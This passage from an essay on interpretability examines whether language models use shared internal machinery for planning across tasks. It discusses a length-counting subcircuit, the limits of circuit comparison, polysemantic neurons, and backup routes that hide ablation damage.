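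The best evidence of shared machinery concerns a much simpler ability, counting down to a target length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B that track how far the model is from that length. They first identified the heads when the model was writing sentences with a set number of words. The same heads were active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, haikus and table cells. For strings of random characters, transplanting the stored length from one prompt into another made the model predict that the string would end at the transplanted length.

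These heads count down to a target, which is useful for steering, but they don't choose the target or the route to it. Most of the evidence for their breadth also comes from observing their activity rather than disabling them. None of the studies found a single planner used across dissimilar domains. The chess and Sokoban studies each show planning in one domain, Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for two small planning tasks, and Dunefsky and colleagues found a shared component that isn't a planner.

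Comparing circuits is an imperfect way to look for a general competence core. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applied standard methods to a mixture of two tasks that a model handles differently. The methods returned one circuit that combined both mechanisms and explained the model's behaviour about as well as two separate circuits did. Slightly different versions of one task, such as addition, could also produce circuits with little in common. A single circuit for proofs and chores might therefore contain two planners, and little overlap between two circuits might not mean that the model has two general ways of planning.

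### Spread-out codes and backup routes

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. If the same neurons help to plan software and to recall recipes, disabling them will harm both abilities even though neither depends on the other, just as an injury can harm two brain functions that lie side by side. Hanna and Ameisen tried to avoid this problem by breaking the network's activity into features that each represent one concept. The opposite problem arises if a planner is spread thinly across a network, as a cat's ability to catch mice is spread across its brain. Disabling the most important 0.1% of neurons may then leave most of the planner working.

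Backup routes can hide damage completely. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind found that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model, a later layer often compensated. This could make abilities that share machinery look separate. Suppose a model uses the same planner for software projects and house moves, but training has given it a backup only for software. Disabling the planner would then ruin only the house moves. Researchers can partly guard against this error by disabling more and more of the network and recording when each ability starts to fail, and by testing simulated lesions in networks whose structure they already know.

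Editing a plan avoids some of these difficulties, because accidental damage rarely changes a system's behavior in a way researchers chose in advance. In a language model, researchers could look for the activity that represents "finish this part before starting that one" while the model plans a program, and transplant it into the model while it plans a house move. If the model then reordered the steps of the move as predicted but could still interpret the request and recall the facts, that would be much better evidence of a shared planner than lower scores on both tasks.
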